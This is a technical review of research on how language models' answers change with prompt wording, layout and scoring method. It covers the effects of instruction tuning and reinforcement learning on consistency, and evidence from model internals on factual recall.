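Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote rules that generate equivalent layouts by varying capitalization, spacing, the separators between fields and the labels of answer options, such as (A) or [A]. They tried 10 random layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

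The median spread was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every test of Llama 2, and the largest spread, for Llama 2 13B, was 76 points. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 layouts, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Large spreads remained in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, after instruction tuning, and with more solved examples in the prompt.

The layout could change which model scored higher. In 14% of cases where either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, the other led by at least 2 points under a different layout.

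Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions instead. They had GPT-3.5 write about 5,000 versions for 25 tasks and discarded the 10% to 16% that were faulty. They added 14 tasks with instructions that people had reworded. The study covers 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million combinations of model, instruction and question.

Mizrahi and colleagues measured how consistently the models ranked in the same order under different instructions. Their statistic, Kendall's W, is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without the letter "l", and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder tasks. On one of the harder tasks, a model called T0pp ranked first of 11 under one instruction and ninth under another. Each score came from only 100 questions,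 so some of the reordering among models with similar scores is probably due to chance.

Very small edits could have large effects, and in opposite directions for different models. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-Large's average performance by 28% but raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model from the same family, by 46%.

Cao and colleagues (2024) studied how models perform with their worst prompts, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* summarises their results. They found the 45-point gap mentioned earlier, between 9.4% with Llama 2 70B chat's worst prompt and about 55% with its best. Average performance rose from the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter model, but the standard deviation across prompts also rose slightly, from 0.133 to 0.156. Part of that increase may come from the higher average, because scores near zero have little room to vary.

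### Whether larger models are steadier

*ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that larger models are less sensitive to the prompt, but *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) concludes that neither more parameters nor instruction tuning necessarily reduces that sensitivity. The two teams measured different things, and both teams' results are more mixed than their conclusions suggest.

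Zhuo and colleagues compare results question by question. When answers are scored as either right or wrong, their sensitivity score is the share of prompt pairs in which one prompt gets a right answer and the other a wrong one. This equals 1 minus pairwise agreement on correctness. If a model answers a question correctly with 11 of 12 prompts, 11 of the 66 pairs disagree, and the score is 0.17. If it answers correctly with nine, the score is 0.41.

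One study tested eight models on four benchmarks with 12 prompts each. Some prompts were plain, while others gave the model a role, made an emotional appeal or specified the form of the answer. Llama 3 70B was the least sensitive to changes in the prompt on average, but the next two were small models, InternLM2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Three Qwen1.5 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, were about as sensitive as one another.

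Model size mattered more when the prompt included solved examples. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, four Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 110 billion parameters were similarly sensitive to rewording when the prompt had no examples. As the researchers added examples, the larger models became less sensitive than the smaller ones.

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the two most accurate models were among the most sensitive to rewording. The last column shows the values we get by applying the earlier variance formula to the published figures.

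| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Sensitivity score | Variance due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.7 | 0.10 | about 20% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 57.9 | 0.15 | about 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.8 | 0.07 | about 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4 | 0.14 | about 39% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 0.15 | about 46% |

Llama 3 70B tended to fail difficult problems with every prompt, while GPT-4o often solved them with some prompts and not others. Zhuo and colleagues describe this as a choice between "stable mediocrities" and "unstable geniuses". GPT-4.1 likewise answered some SimpleQA questions correctly with only some prompts.

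### How POSIX measures sensitivity

Chatterjee and colleagues use the probabilities behind the answers. Let xᵢ and xⱼ be two wordings of a prompt, and let yⱼ be the model's answer to xⱼ, with a length of Lⱼ tokens. The POSIX index is the average, over all ordered pairs of different wordings and then over all prompts, of

|ln P(yⱼ given xᵢ) − ln P(yⱼ given xⱼ)| / Lⱼ

This index measures how much the probability of an answer changes when the model is given the other wording instead of the one that produced the answer. An index of 0 means the probability never changes, and an index of 0.69 means it typically changes by a factor of two per token.

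The index can disagree completely with a comparison of answers, as in this invented example with one-token answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Edinburgh, first wording | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Probability of Edinburgh, second wording | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Probability of London, first wording | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Probability of London, second wording | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Most probable answers | Edinburgh, Edinburgh | Edinburgh, London |
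| Pairwise agreement | 100% | 0% |
| POSIX index | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Under greedy decoding, Model A answers Edinburgh for both wordings, but it assigns that answer a much lower probability in the second. Under sampling, it would give a different answer to the second wording more than half the time. Model B assigns nearly equal probabilities to its top answers in both wordings, so a tiny shift changes its answer.

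The index is also calculated without checking whether answers are right, so higher accuracy does not automatically lower it, although it tends to lower Zhuo and colleagues' score.

Chatterjee and colleagues used the exam questions in MMLU and 5,000 general requests from the Alpaca dataset. For each prompt, they made 20 paraphrases, 20 versions with a different layout and 20 with spelling mistakes. The table gives the index for the smaller and larger model in each pair.

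| Models | MMLU, reworded | MMLU, new layout | Alpaca, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B → 13B | 0.160 → 0.093 | 1.12 → 1.16 | 0.25 → 0.23 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B → 13B | 0.135 → 0.095 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.66 → 0.59 |
| OLMo, 1B → 7B | 0.102 → 0.189 | 0.90 → 1.67 | 0.19 → 0.28 |

When prompts are paraphrased, the larger Llama 2 model is steadier in every comparison, but the larger OLMo model is less steady in both of its comparisons. The evidence against larger models being steadier therefore depends on OLMo and on changes of layout. Three pairs of models, two of them from the same family, are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

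Instruction tuning had equally mixed effects.

| Base model → tuned model | MMLU, reworded | MMLU, new layout | Alpaca, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.160 → 0.135 | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.25 → 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.110 → 0.134 | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.108 → 0.126 | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.189 → 0.831 | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.28 → 0.63 |

The tuned models were usually less sensitive to layout on MMLU, but all four were more sensitive to paraphrases of the Alpaca requests. That doesn't necessarily mean they contradicted themselves more. Chatterjee and colleagues note that two answers with the same meaning can have very different probabilities if they use different words. Some of their paraphrases also invite different replies. For example, they reworded "How much do you know about Buddhism?" as "Can you share your knowledge of Buddhism with me?", which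 is more clearly a request for an explanation.

What a model is trained on also matters. When Chatterjee and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B only on FLAN, a collection with many multiple-choice questions and prompt layouts, the model's index for new layouts on MMLU fell from 1.12 to 0.23. Its index for paraphrases hardly changed, at 0.163.

Adding one solved example to the prompt helped more reliably than model size or tuning. It lowered the base Llama 2 7B's index on MMLU from 0.160 to 0.035 for paraphrases and from 1.12 to 0.51 for layouts. Zhuo and colleagues also found that the first example gave the largest improvement, and examples had a similar effect in the MyriadLAMA tests of fill-in-the-blank facts.

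### Scoring errors that look like sensitivity

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program fails to recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such errors explain much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each, and compared two ways of scoring on five of the benchmarks. Rigid scoring compares the probabilities of the answer options or looks for text in a fixed form. The other method uses a separate model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each answer means the same as the correct one.

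The difference was largest on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, depending on the prompt. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so with some prompts rigid scoring presumably failed to detect the model's real choices. When the judge did the scoring, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5. For Llama 2 7B chat, an older model, it fell from 14 points to 2.

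Automatic scoring does not always cause this problem. On competition mathematics, Hua and colleagues scored answers with a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and the results were about as stable as the judge's.

Their objection applies to much of the earlier evidence. Sclar and colleagues chose answers by comparing probabilities, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on 29 of their 39 tasks. Both studies may therefore overstate how often the models' answers really changed. But an answer in the wrong form can still be a practical failure if another program has to read it.

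Janeiro and colleagues found a related problem in the wording of the answer options. When the scoring program takes the most probable option as the model's answer, the result depends on both whether the option is correct and how familiar its phrasing is. On one ecology question, their English model gave "mutualism" a probability of about 2.7% and the correct option, "parasite-host", about 1.5%. When they reworded the correct option as "parasitism", its probability rose to about 61%.

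Their alternative, ParaEval, adds up to five paraphrases of every answer option and scores each option by its most probable version. To test it, they trained English models on one set of texts and Spanish models on a translation of the same texts. The English models led on MMLU by 2.7 to 3.8 points with standard scoring but by about half a point with ParaEval, so most of the lead had come from phrasing.

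They also tested four existing models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. Rewording only the correct option raised English scores by 3 to 13 points. This exaggerates the effect, because the right answer gets several chances to be chosen while each wrong answer gets one. When every option had paraphrases, the English scores changed by between −3.3 and +1.4 points. Many answers can change even when the score changes little, as happened with the small Spanish model.

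Larger models were less affected by the wording of the correct option. On MMLU, rewording that option raised English scores by 28 to 29 points for Janeiro and colleagues' own models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, but by 9 to 13 points for the four large models. The large models were also trained very differently, so size may not be the only cause.

### What remains after better scoring

Hua and colleagues' own data show that results on individual questions still change with the prompt under better scoring. They had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions overall, and mixed on the rest.

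| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same result under all 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Gemma 2 9B | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma 2 9B | 80% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Gemma 2 9B | 52% |

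Gemma 2's judged score on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of only half a point, yet seven of the 50 questions had mixed results. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, as in the ten-question example. Hua and colleagues treat the 73% as evidence that prompts have minimal impact. That conclusion seems too strong for GPQA, where nearly half of the questions had mixed results.

These figures depend on the number of prompts. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of results, avoids that problem. It ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 on the six benchmarks, so the prompt accounted for roughly 21% to 33% of the variance in right and wrong answers.

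Rankings also remained unstable on some benchmarks. When the judge did the scoring, the average correlation between rankings of four open models under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA. Adding three commercial models raised the GPQA correlation to 0.90, probably because models are easier to rank when their abilities vary more. Janeiro and colleagues also cite the Brittlebench tests of 2026, in which changes to the prompt altered how models ranked in most comparisons.

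Hua and colleagues mostly changed the instruction and layout rather than the question. Rewording the question can have a larger effect. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, reworded about 300 questions from each part of ARC but not the answer options. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% on the easy questions and from 89% to 83% on the hard ones. Mistral 7B's fell from 84% to 74% on the easy questions and from 75% to 69% on the hard ones.

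More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Navarro Carranza suggests that the models may have memorised the published questions, though the study did not check for this. Faulty paraphrases are another possible cause. Each of the two small models wrote the rewordings for the other, and some rewordings added or dropped information.

### How far the results apply to factual recall

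Few of these benchmarks mainly test whether a model can recall a fact. Many of the tasks involve spelling, programming or reasoning, and most of the factual questions are multiple-choice, so the model has to recognise the answer rather than produce it. Chatterjee and colleagues found that layout had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions, while paraphrasing usually had the largest effect on open-ended requests. The big spreads that Sclar and colleagues found for layouts are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a person asks a factual question in plain words.

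Models seem less sensitive to rewording on the tasks closest to factual recall, but the evidence is limited. Mizrahi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between instructions on one of their tasks, called Hindu knowledge. Zhuo and colleagues tested rewordings of difficult user requests and found that reply quality varied less when a request drew on established knowledge, as with an IT problem, than when it required a script or a chart.

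SimpleQA offers the most direct comparison between rewording a question and rewording the sentence before it. Hua and colleagues kept the benchmark's questions word for word and changed only the preceding sentence, for example to "Channel your inner detective: examine the next question and present your findings." GPT-4.1-mini was right with some versions of that sentence and wrong with others on 12% of the questions. When Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves, the same model was right in some wordings and wrong in others on about 14%. The 12% is six questions out of 50, so the true rates may be further apart. Still, a model's answer to a factual question can evidently change even when the question stays the same.

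## The same model before and after instruction tuning

A base model and its instruction-tuned version have the same size and pretraining, and presumably store most of the same facts. If the tuned version answers reworded questions more consistently, the tuning is the likely cause. A difference in consistency between two models of different sizes can have several causes, because the models usually also differ in design, training text and later training.

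The two versions are hard to compare fairly because a prompt that suits the base model, which only continues text, may not suit the tuned one. Using one prompt for both favours one of them, but if researchers use a different prompt for each, the prompts as well as the tuning could explain any difference in the answers.

There is good reason to expect instruction tuning to help, because instruction data contains the same request in many forms. One user asks for "the main points" of an article and another for "a short summary", and similar responses suit both. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) argue in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* that such data could teach a model to treat different wordings alike. The argument is weaker for facts than for requests, because the data may contain thousands of requests for a summary but probably doesn't contain even one question about where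 Anne Redpath died.

### Ten tuned versions of LLaMA-7B

Fierro and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B with ten versions of it that another team had tuned. That team used the same procedure for each version but a different dataset, with between 15,000 and 210,000 examples. People wrote some of the datasets, and language models generated others. The table gives results on ParaRel, the fill-in-the-blank test of facts, and on the exam questions in MMLU. The spread for MMLU is measured across three versions of the instruction.

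| Tuning data | ParaRel accuracy (%) | ParaRel agreement (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) | MMLU spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.8 | 81.9 | 31.1 | 1.6 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 72.2 | 84.8 | 43.7 | 0.7 |
| Alpaca | 72.5 | 84.5 | 42.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 Alpaca | 73.2 | 84.5 | 42.6 | 0.3 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 72.7 | 84.1 | 44.3 | 0.2 |
| Baize | 71.6 | 83.8 | 41.2 | 0.5 |
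| ShareGPT | 72.0 | 83.8 | 45.3 | 0.3 |
| Dolly | 73.6 | 83.0 | 37.7 | 0.5 |
| Flan v2 | 71.8 | 82.3 | 45.2 | 0.3 |
| Chain-of-thought | 70.5 | 81.9 | 42.3 | 0.7 |
| Open Assistant | 69.6 | 80.5 | 33.6 | 1.1 |

Instruction tuning hardly changed how consistently the model answered reworded factual prompts. Agreement was 81.9% for the base model and between 80.5% and 84.8% for the ten tuned versions. Fierro and colleagues count a change as meaningful only if it exceeds 1.4 points, the standard deviation of the base model's agreement when they changed the text around the sentence. Six of the tuned versions improved by more than that, and the other four did not differ meaningfully from the base model.

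On average, the ten versions gained only 1.4 points in agreement and 0.2 points in accuracy on ParaRel, so this is one comparison in which agreement rose more than accuracy. The two still tended to move together, and the Open Assistant version was both the least accurate and the least consistent.

MMLU accuracy, by contrast, rose by an average of almost 11 points. The base model's 31% was not far above the 25% expected from random guessing, so the model may have had trouble with the multiple-choice format rather than the subject matter. ParaRel prompts are unfinished sentences, which a base model can already complete.

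Training on Flan v2, whose instruction templates were deliberately made more varied, raised ParaRel agreement by only 0.4 points, which counts against the idea that varied phrasing makes models more consistent about facts. The gain was much larger on a set of classification tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. After further training on each task, the Flan v2 version gave an original and its paraphrase the same label 89.4% of the time, the highest figure of the ten, compared with 84.7% for the base model. Varied templates may therefore have helped with reworded tasks but not with reworded facts, although Flan v2 differs from the other datasets in many other ways.

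The agreement figures are not comparable with the 67% that Hagström and colleagues measured for the same base model on their cleaned-up version of ParaRel. The prompts also differed between the base and tuned models. The base model's prompt put text such as "Everyone knows that" before the sentence, while the tuned models' prompt included an instruction to complete it. This difference could partly explain a change of two or three points.

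Two other pairs of models changed more, in opposite directions.

| Base → tuned | ParaRel accuracy | ParaRel agreement | MMLU accuracy | MMLU spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL → FlanT5-XL | 48.1 → 55.0 | 75.5 → 80.1 | 24.9 → 48.5 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| Falcon-7B → Falcon-Instruct | 63.5 → 55.0 | 76.2 → 72.2 | 25.1 → 25.7 | 3.8 → 3.8 |

In both pairs, accuracy on ParaRel changed by more points than agreement did. FlanT5-XL gained 7 points in accuracy and 5 in agreement, while Falcon-Instruct lost 8.5 points in accuracy and 4 in agreement. In relative terms, however, FlanT5-XL's failures fell more for agreement than for accuracy: it had 19% fewer disagreements and 13% fewer wrong answers. Fierro and colleagues suggest that their prompts may not have suited Falcon-Instruct.

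### Tuning on a single instruction

Many companies tune a model for one task using one fixed instruction. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested whether this kind of tuning also makes a model less sensitive to rewording of the instruction. The task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query, which requires no recall of facts because the passage is in the prompt.

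Choi tuned three sizes of Qwen3 on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages, using either a short instruction or a longer one that defined relevance in detail. Each model then ranked passages under ten other versions of the instruction. The score is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top, and a perfect ranking scores 100. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of the score across the ten versions.

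| Qwen3 size | Average score before | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction | Sensitivity before | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.5 | 52.4 | 50.2 | 9.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 billion | 63.8 | 72.4 | 71.0 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.0 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Before tuning, the larger models were much less sensitive to the choice of instruction. The smallest model scored from 20 to 48 depending on the instruction. Tuning cut sensitivity by 54% to 71% at the two smaller sizes. At 8 billion parameters, neither change in sensitivity was distinguishable from chance, perhaps because there was little sensitivity to remove.

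Higher scores alone don't explain the improvement in consistency. After tuning, the 1.7-billion-parameter model still scored lower than the untuned 4-billion-parameter one, but it varied slightly less between instructions. The improvement also didn't require varied instructions during this tuning, but all three models had already been through general instruction tuning, which included varied phrasing. The study therefore measures the effect of additional tuning and doesn't test how a base model would respond.

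The 8-billion-parameter model was reliably more sensitive after tuning on the detailed instruction than after tuning on the short one, and a third, fairly detailed instruction gave almost the same result as the longest. After tuning on the detailed version, the model's average score rose, but its score fell slightly, from 70.2 to 69.0, with a one-line instruction that asked only whether the passage answers the query. The model may have come to rely on details that the one-line instruction lacks. Choi could not confirm this, because the three training instructions differed in both length and explicitness. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and Mistral-7B did not show it.

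On a second task, judging whether a product matches a shopping query, whether tuning raised sensitivity depended on the scoring method. When the 8-billion-parameter model wrote its answer, tuning raised sensitivity from 1.2 points to 1.4 or 1.7. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two possible labels, sensitivity fell from 1.4 to 1.2 or stayed at 1.4. The model wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time, so badly formatted answers did not cause the discrepancy. The differences are small, but they are as large as many of the effects such studies report.

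### When tuning makes a model more sensitive

The POSIX index had given mixed results for tuned models. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, examined the tuning procedure itself. Conventional tuning trains the model to predict only the response, not the prompt. The study gave predicting the prompt and predicting the response separate weights between 0 and 1, with conventional tuning corresponding to 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response. The researchers tuned five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets with 35 combinations of weights, which produced 525 tuned models.

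They then calculated the POSIX index for the 5,000 Alpaca requests and variants from the earlier POSIX study. Conventionally tuned models were often more sensitive than the base model, and Llama 3 8B became more sensitive with all three datasets. Conventional tuning gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. This result means little, because any one of the 35 settings would by chance come first in fewer than one of the 15 combinations on average.

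Sensitivity consistently fell as the weight on the response fell. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that full weight on the response leads a model to memorise typical response patterns. Conventional tuning also lowered the probability that models assigned to the prompts, which may reflect poorer modelling of the instructions.

As with the earlier POSIX results, higher sensitivity does not mean that tuned models contradict themselves more often. Alpaca was also one of the three tuning datasets, so some of the models had probably trained on the original wordings. Still, the findings show that tuning does not always lower every measure of sensitivity. In the 2024 *Nature* study by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, models with more training after pretraining gave steadier results across natural phrasings.

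### Reinforcement learning and reworded problems

After instruction tuning, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics, a program can reward an answer just for being correct. This training could make a model more consistent by strengthening correct answers however a question is worded, or less consistent, since it rewards correct answers only on the training prompts.

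Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, used 100 competition problems, with three paraphrases of each, to test models at several stages of training. A model counted as solving a paraphrase if at least one of 16 sampled attempts was right, a generous standard. For the second stage, the researchers trained the base models on worked solutions, mostly from a stronger model. The third stage is the developer's released version, which the developer trained from the same base model, not from the second-stage model.

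| Model | Stage | Solved in all three wordings (%) | Solved in at least one (%) | Solved in only some (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Base | 26 | 53 | 27 |
| | Worked solutions | 58 | 75 | 17 |
| | Released version | 84 | 89 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | Base | 33 | 55 | 22 |
| | Worked solutions | 65 | 81 | 16 |
| | Released version | 87 | 90 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | Base | 5 | 22 | 17 |
| | Worked solutions | 21 | 46 | 25 |
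| | Released version | 20 | 45 | 25 |

Further training made the Qwen3 models far more consistent. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 58 points on problems solved in all three wordings and 36 points on problems solved in at least one. Qwen trained these two versions by having larger models correct the smaller models' own attempts, not by reinforcement learning.

The released DeepSeek-Math model was trained with reinforcement learning. It was more likely than the version trained on worked solutions to solve a problem on a single attempt, but it was no more consistent. Compared with the base model, both had more problems that they solved in some wordings but not others, as happens with partial learning. DeepSeek started its reinforcement learning from its own tuned model, so this is not a strict before-and-after test.

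*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, between copies of one model trained in different ways. The maths problems stayed the same, but the prompt told the model to act as one of 16 characters, such as an expert or a person in an unrelated job. On MATH-500, the starting model's accuracy ranged from 28.6% to 46.0% depending on the character. The range was 34.0% to 49.6% after reinforcement learning, and 30.3% to 37.2% after training on correct answers instead.

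Oh and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes models more robust to such instructions. Their stability score, the worst accuracy divided by the best, rose from 0.62 to 0.68. But this ratio rises whenever both accuracies increase by the same amount, and the standard deviation across characters stayed at 3.8 points. Training on correct answers produced a steadier model, with a stability score of 0.81, but cut average accuracy from 42.5% to 34.6%, mostly by lowering the high scores.

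In some cases, reinforcement learning improves performance only on the prompt format used in training. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, used it to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. With the original prompt template, the model's average accuracy over seven sets of questions rose from 49.9% to 52.2%. With reworded templates, the trained model scored 49.2%, slightly below the 49.9% from before training.

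Tang and colleagues attribute part of this to the reward, which the model receives only when both its answer and its format are right. The model therefore learns the format along with the task, so some of the lost accuracy may come from failing to format answers as a new template requires.

### Later training and factual answers

Reinforcement learning can also make models much better at recalling facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for correct short answers, then tested them on facts that were not in the training questions. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 46%. Its accuracy was 29% after training on the correct answers instead, and 30% after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses.

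Most of the gain came from questions that the models could already answer correctly some of the time. If the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 samples before training, the trained model's most probable answer was right about half the time. If it had never appeared, the most probable answer was right only 6% to 13% of the time. On SimpleQA, where the models started at 4% to 5%, none gained a full percentage point.

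Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. They tested Qwen3 8B on facts that are common in web text but that it had failed to recall in three attempts. After reinforcement learning on unrelated facts, the model recalled 10.1% of the missed facts, compared with 1.0% after ordinary tuning on the same data.

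Neither study asked its questions in several wordings, so the effect on agreement is uncertain. It depends on whether the right answer becomes dominant in every wording or only in some. Indirect evidence suggests that the gains are not tied to one phrasing. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on one set of questions and tested it on others with different subjects and styles. Accuracy rose in every combination of training and test sets that did not involve SimpleQA.

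Direct evidence on preference training is even scarcer. Chatterjee and colleagues applied it to all their tuned models but reported only benchmark scores for that stage. Its effect on other kinds of sensitivity seems to depend on the data. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how features of a supplied text, such as how many words it shares with the question, affect a model's use of that text. Preference training reduced the influence of these features in one Llama model and increased it in another, and the direction largely matched differences between the preferred and rejected responses in each dataset. Later reinforcement learning mostly kept the same direction.

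Preference training can also change how often a model declines to answer, which strongly affects measured consistency. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found that preference training increased the number of factually supported claims and refusals from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) argues that later training makes models more prone to confident errors. Such errors could well recur when a question is reworded, which would raise agreement between the answers. A model gave confident wrong answers to 7.7% of factual queries after preference training on one widely used dataset, and to 7.3% after training on another.

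### Reworded instructions and reworded facts

The ParaRel experiment with LLaMA-7B varied both the text around each sentence and the wording of the fact, so it allows a rough comparison of the two. When the surrounding text changed, the agreement score had a standard deviation of 1.4 points for the base model and 0.1 to 0.8 points for the tuned versions. This difference is only suggestive, because the surrounding texts were not the same for the base and tuned models. Disagreement between wordings of the facts fell proportionally much less, from 18.1% for the base model to an average of 16.7% for the tuned versions. On MMLU, the average spread between instructions fell from 1.6 points to 0.5.

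The difference probably arises because one instruction applies to every question in a benchmark. A model that learns to recognise a request for a short answer, or for one of four options, can use that skill on all of them, but no similar skill works for every fact. To answer consistently about Anne Redpath's death, a model must connect "passed away in" and "life ended in" to the same stored information, and it gets little practice at this from general instruction data.

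Better training therefore seems to make a model more reliable at giving the kind of answer a person wants, especially if the model is small and the new prompt resembles those it trained on. On reworded factual questions, instruction tuning helped LLaMA-7B by a few points at most and T5-XL by about five, and it made Falcon worse. All three models are old. Current models go through far more reinforcement learning, which can recover facts that ordinary tuning does not, but its effect on whether they answer rewordings of the same factual question the same way is still largely unmeasured.

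## Evidence from inside the models and from their training data

A language model generates each answer from the words it is given, whereas a database looks up the same entry however the request is phrased. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, described being able to query stored facts in any natural phrasing as a major and underexplored benefit of using models in place of databases. Later research on how models recall facts, and on their training data, helps explain why a model can store more facts without being able to recall them for every wording of a question.

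### How a model recalls a fact

A model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token in the prompt and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which changes each token's vector separately. After the final layer, the model predicts the next token from the last token's vector.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this process in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. They used about 1,200 facts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. One of their examples is "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is Apple. They describe three steps:

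1. MLPs in the early layers add information about the subject to the vector of its last token, "Music".
2. Attention carries the relation, ownership, to the last token of the prompt, "by".
3. In later layers, attention uses the relation to extract the right attribute, Apple, from the subject's vector.

To see what a vector contains, the researchers treated it as if it came from the final layer and listed the tokens it made most probable. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

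They tested the other two steps by stopping the last token from receiving information from parts of the prompt. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the sentence in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%, which suggests that the relation reaches the last token before the attribute does. In 68% of prompts, the final answer was the top token in attention's update to the last token's vector in at least one layer, compared with 31% for MLP updates.

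This account may not apply equally to every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs play a key role in storing facts in GPT-style models, but finds that attention matters more in Qwen models.

Geva and colleagues' account suggests where a rewording could change the answer, although they did not compare different wordings of the same fact. In these models, information only moves forward through the text. "Anne Redpath passed away in" and "Anne Redpath's life ended in" therefore produce the same vector for the painter's name, and the answers can diverge only in the later steps. "Life ended in" could lead to a year or to "poverty" as easily as to a city, so the vector at the last token may encode less clearly that the answer should be a place. Attention may then extract the wrong attribute, such as another city connected to Redpath.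 A full question like "Where did Anne Redpath die?" also changes the words before the name, so it can affect the first step too.

The first step matters even when the name's vector is the same. If that vector favours Edinburgh only slightly over London, a small difference in the later steps is enough to change the answer, but the answer should stay the same under most rewordings if the vector favours Edinburgh strongly.

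### Similar vectors do not guarantee similar answers

If a model represented meaning separately from wording, two paraphrases of a sentence about Wales should produce similar vectors. Elazar and colleagues tested this on ParaRel, using the final-layer vector that BERT and related models produce for the blank. The vectors grouped mainly by sentence pattern rather than by subject, even for capitals, on which BERT-large's answers are very consistent.

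The strength of this grouping also had almost no correlation with how consistently a model answered for each relation, except in one variant of BERT-large, where the correlation was about 0.4. A model can evidently reach the same answer from quite different vectors. Elazar and colleagues suggest that only part of the vector determines the answer and the rest reflects features of the sentence that don't affect the answer.

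For LLaMA-7B and its ten instruction-tuned versions, Fierro and colleagues measured how much more similar the vectors of paraphrases were than those of unrelated sentences. On ParaRel, tuning raised this difference from 0.47 to between 0.51 and 0.63. But among the tuned versions, the correlation between this difference and agreement, calculated from the published figures, was only about 0.1. The version tuned on chain-of-thought data had the second-largest difference but the same agreement as the base model.

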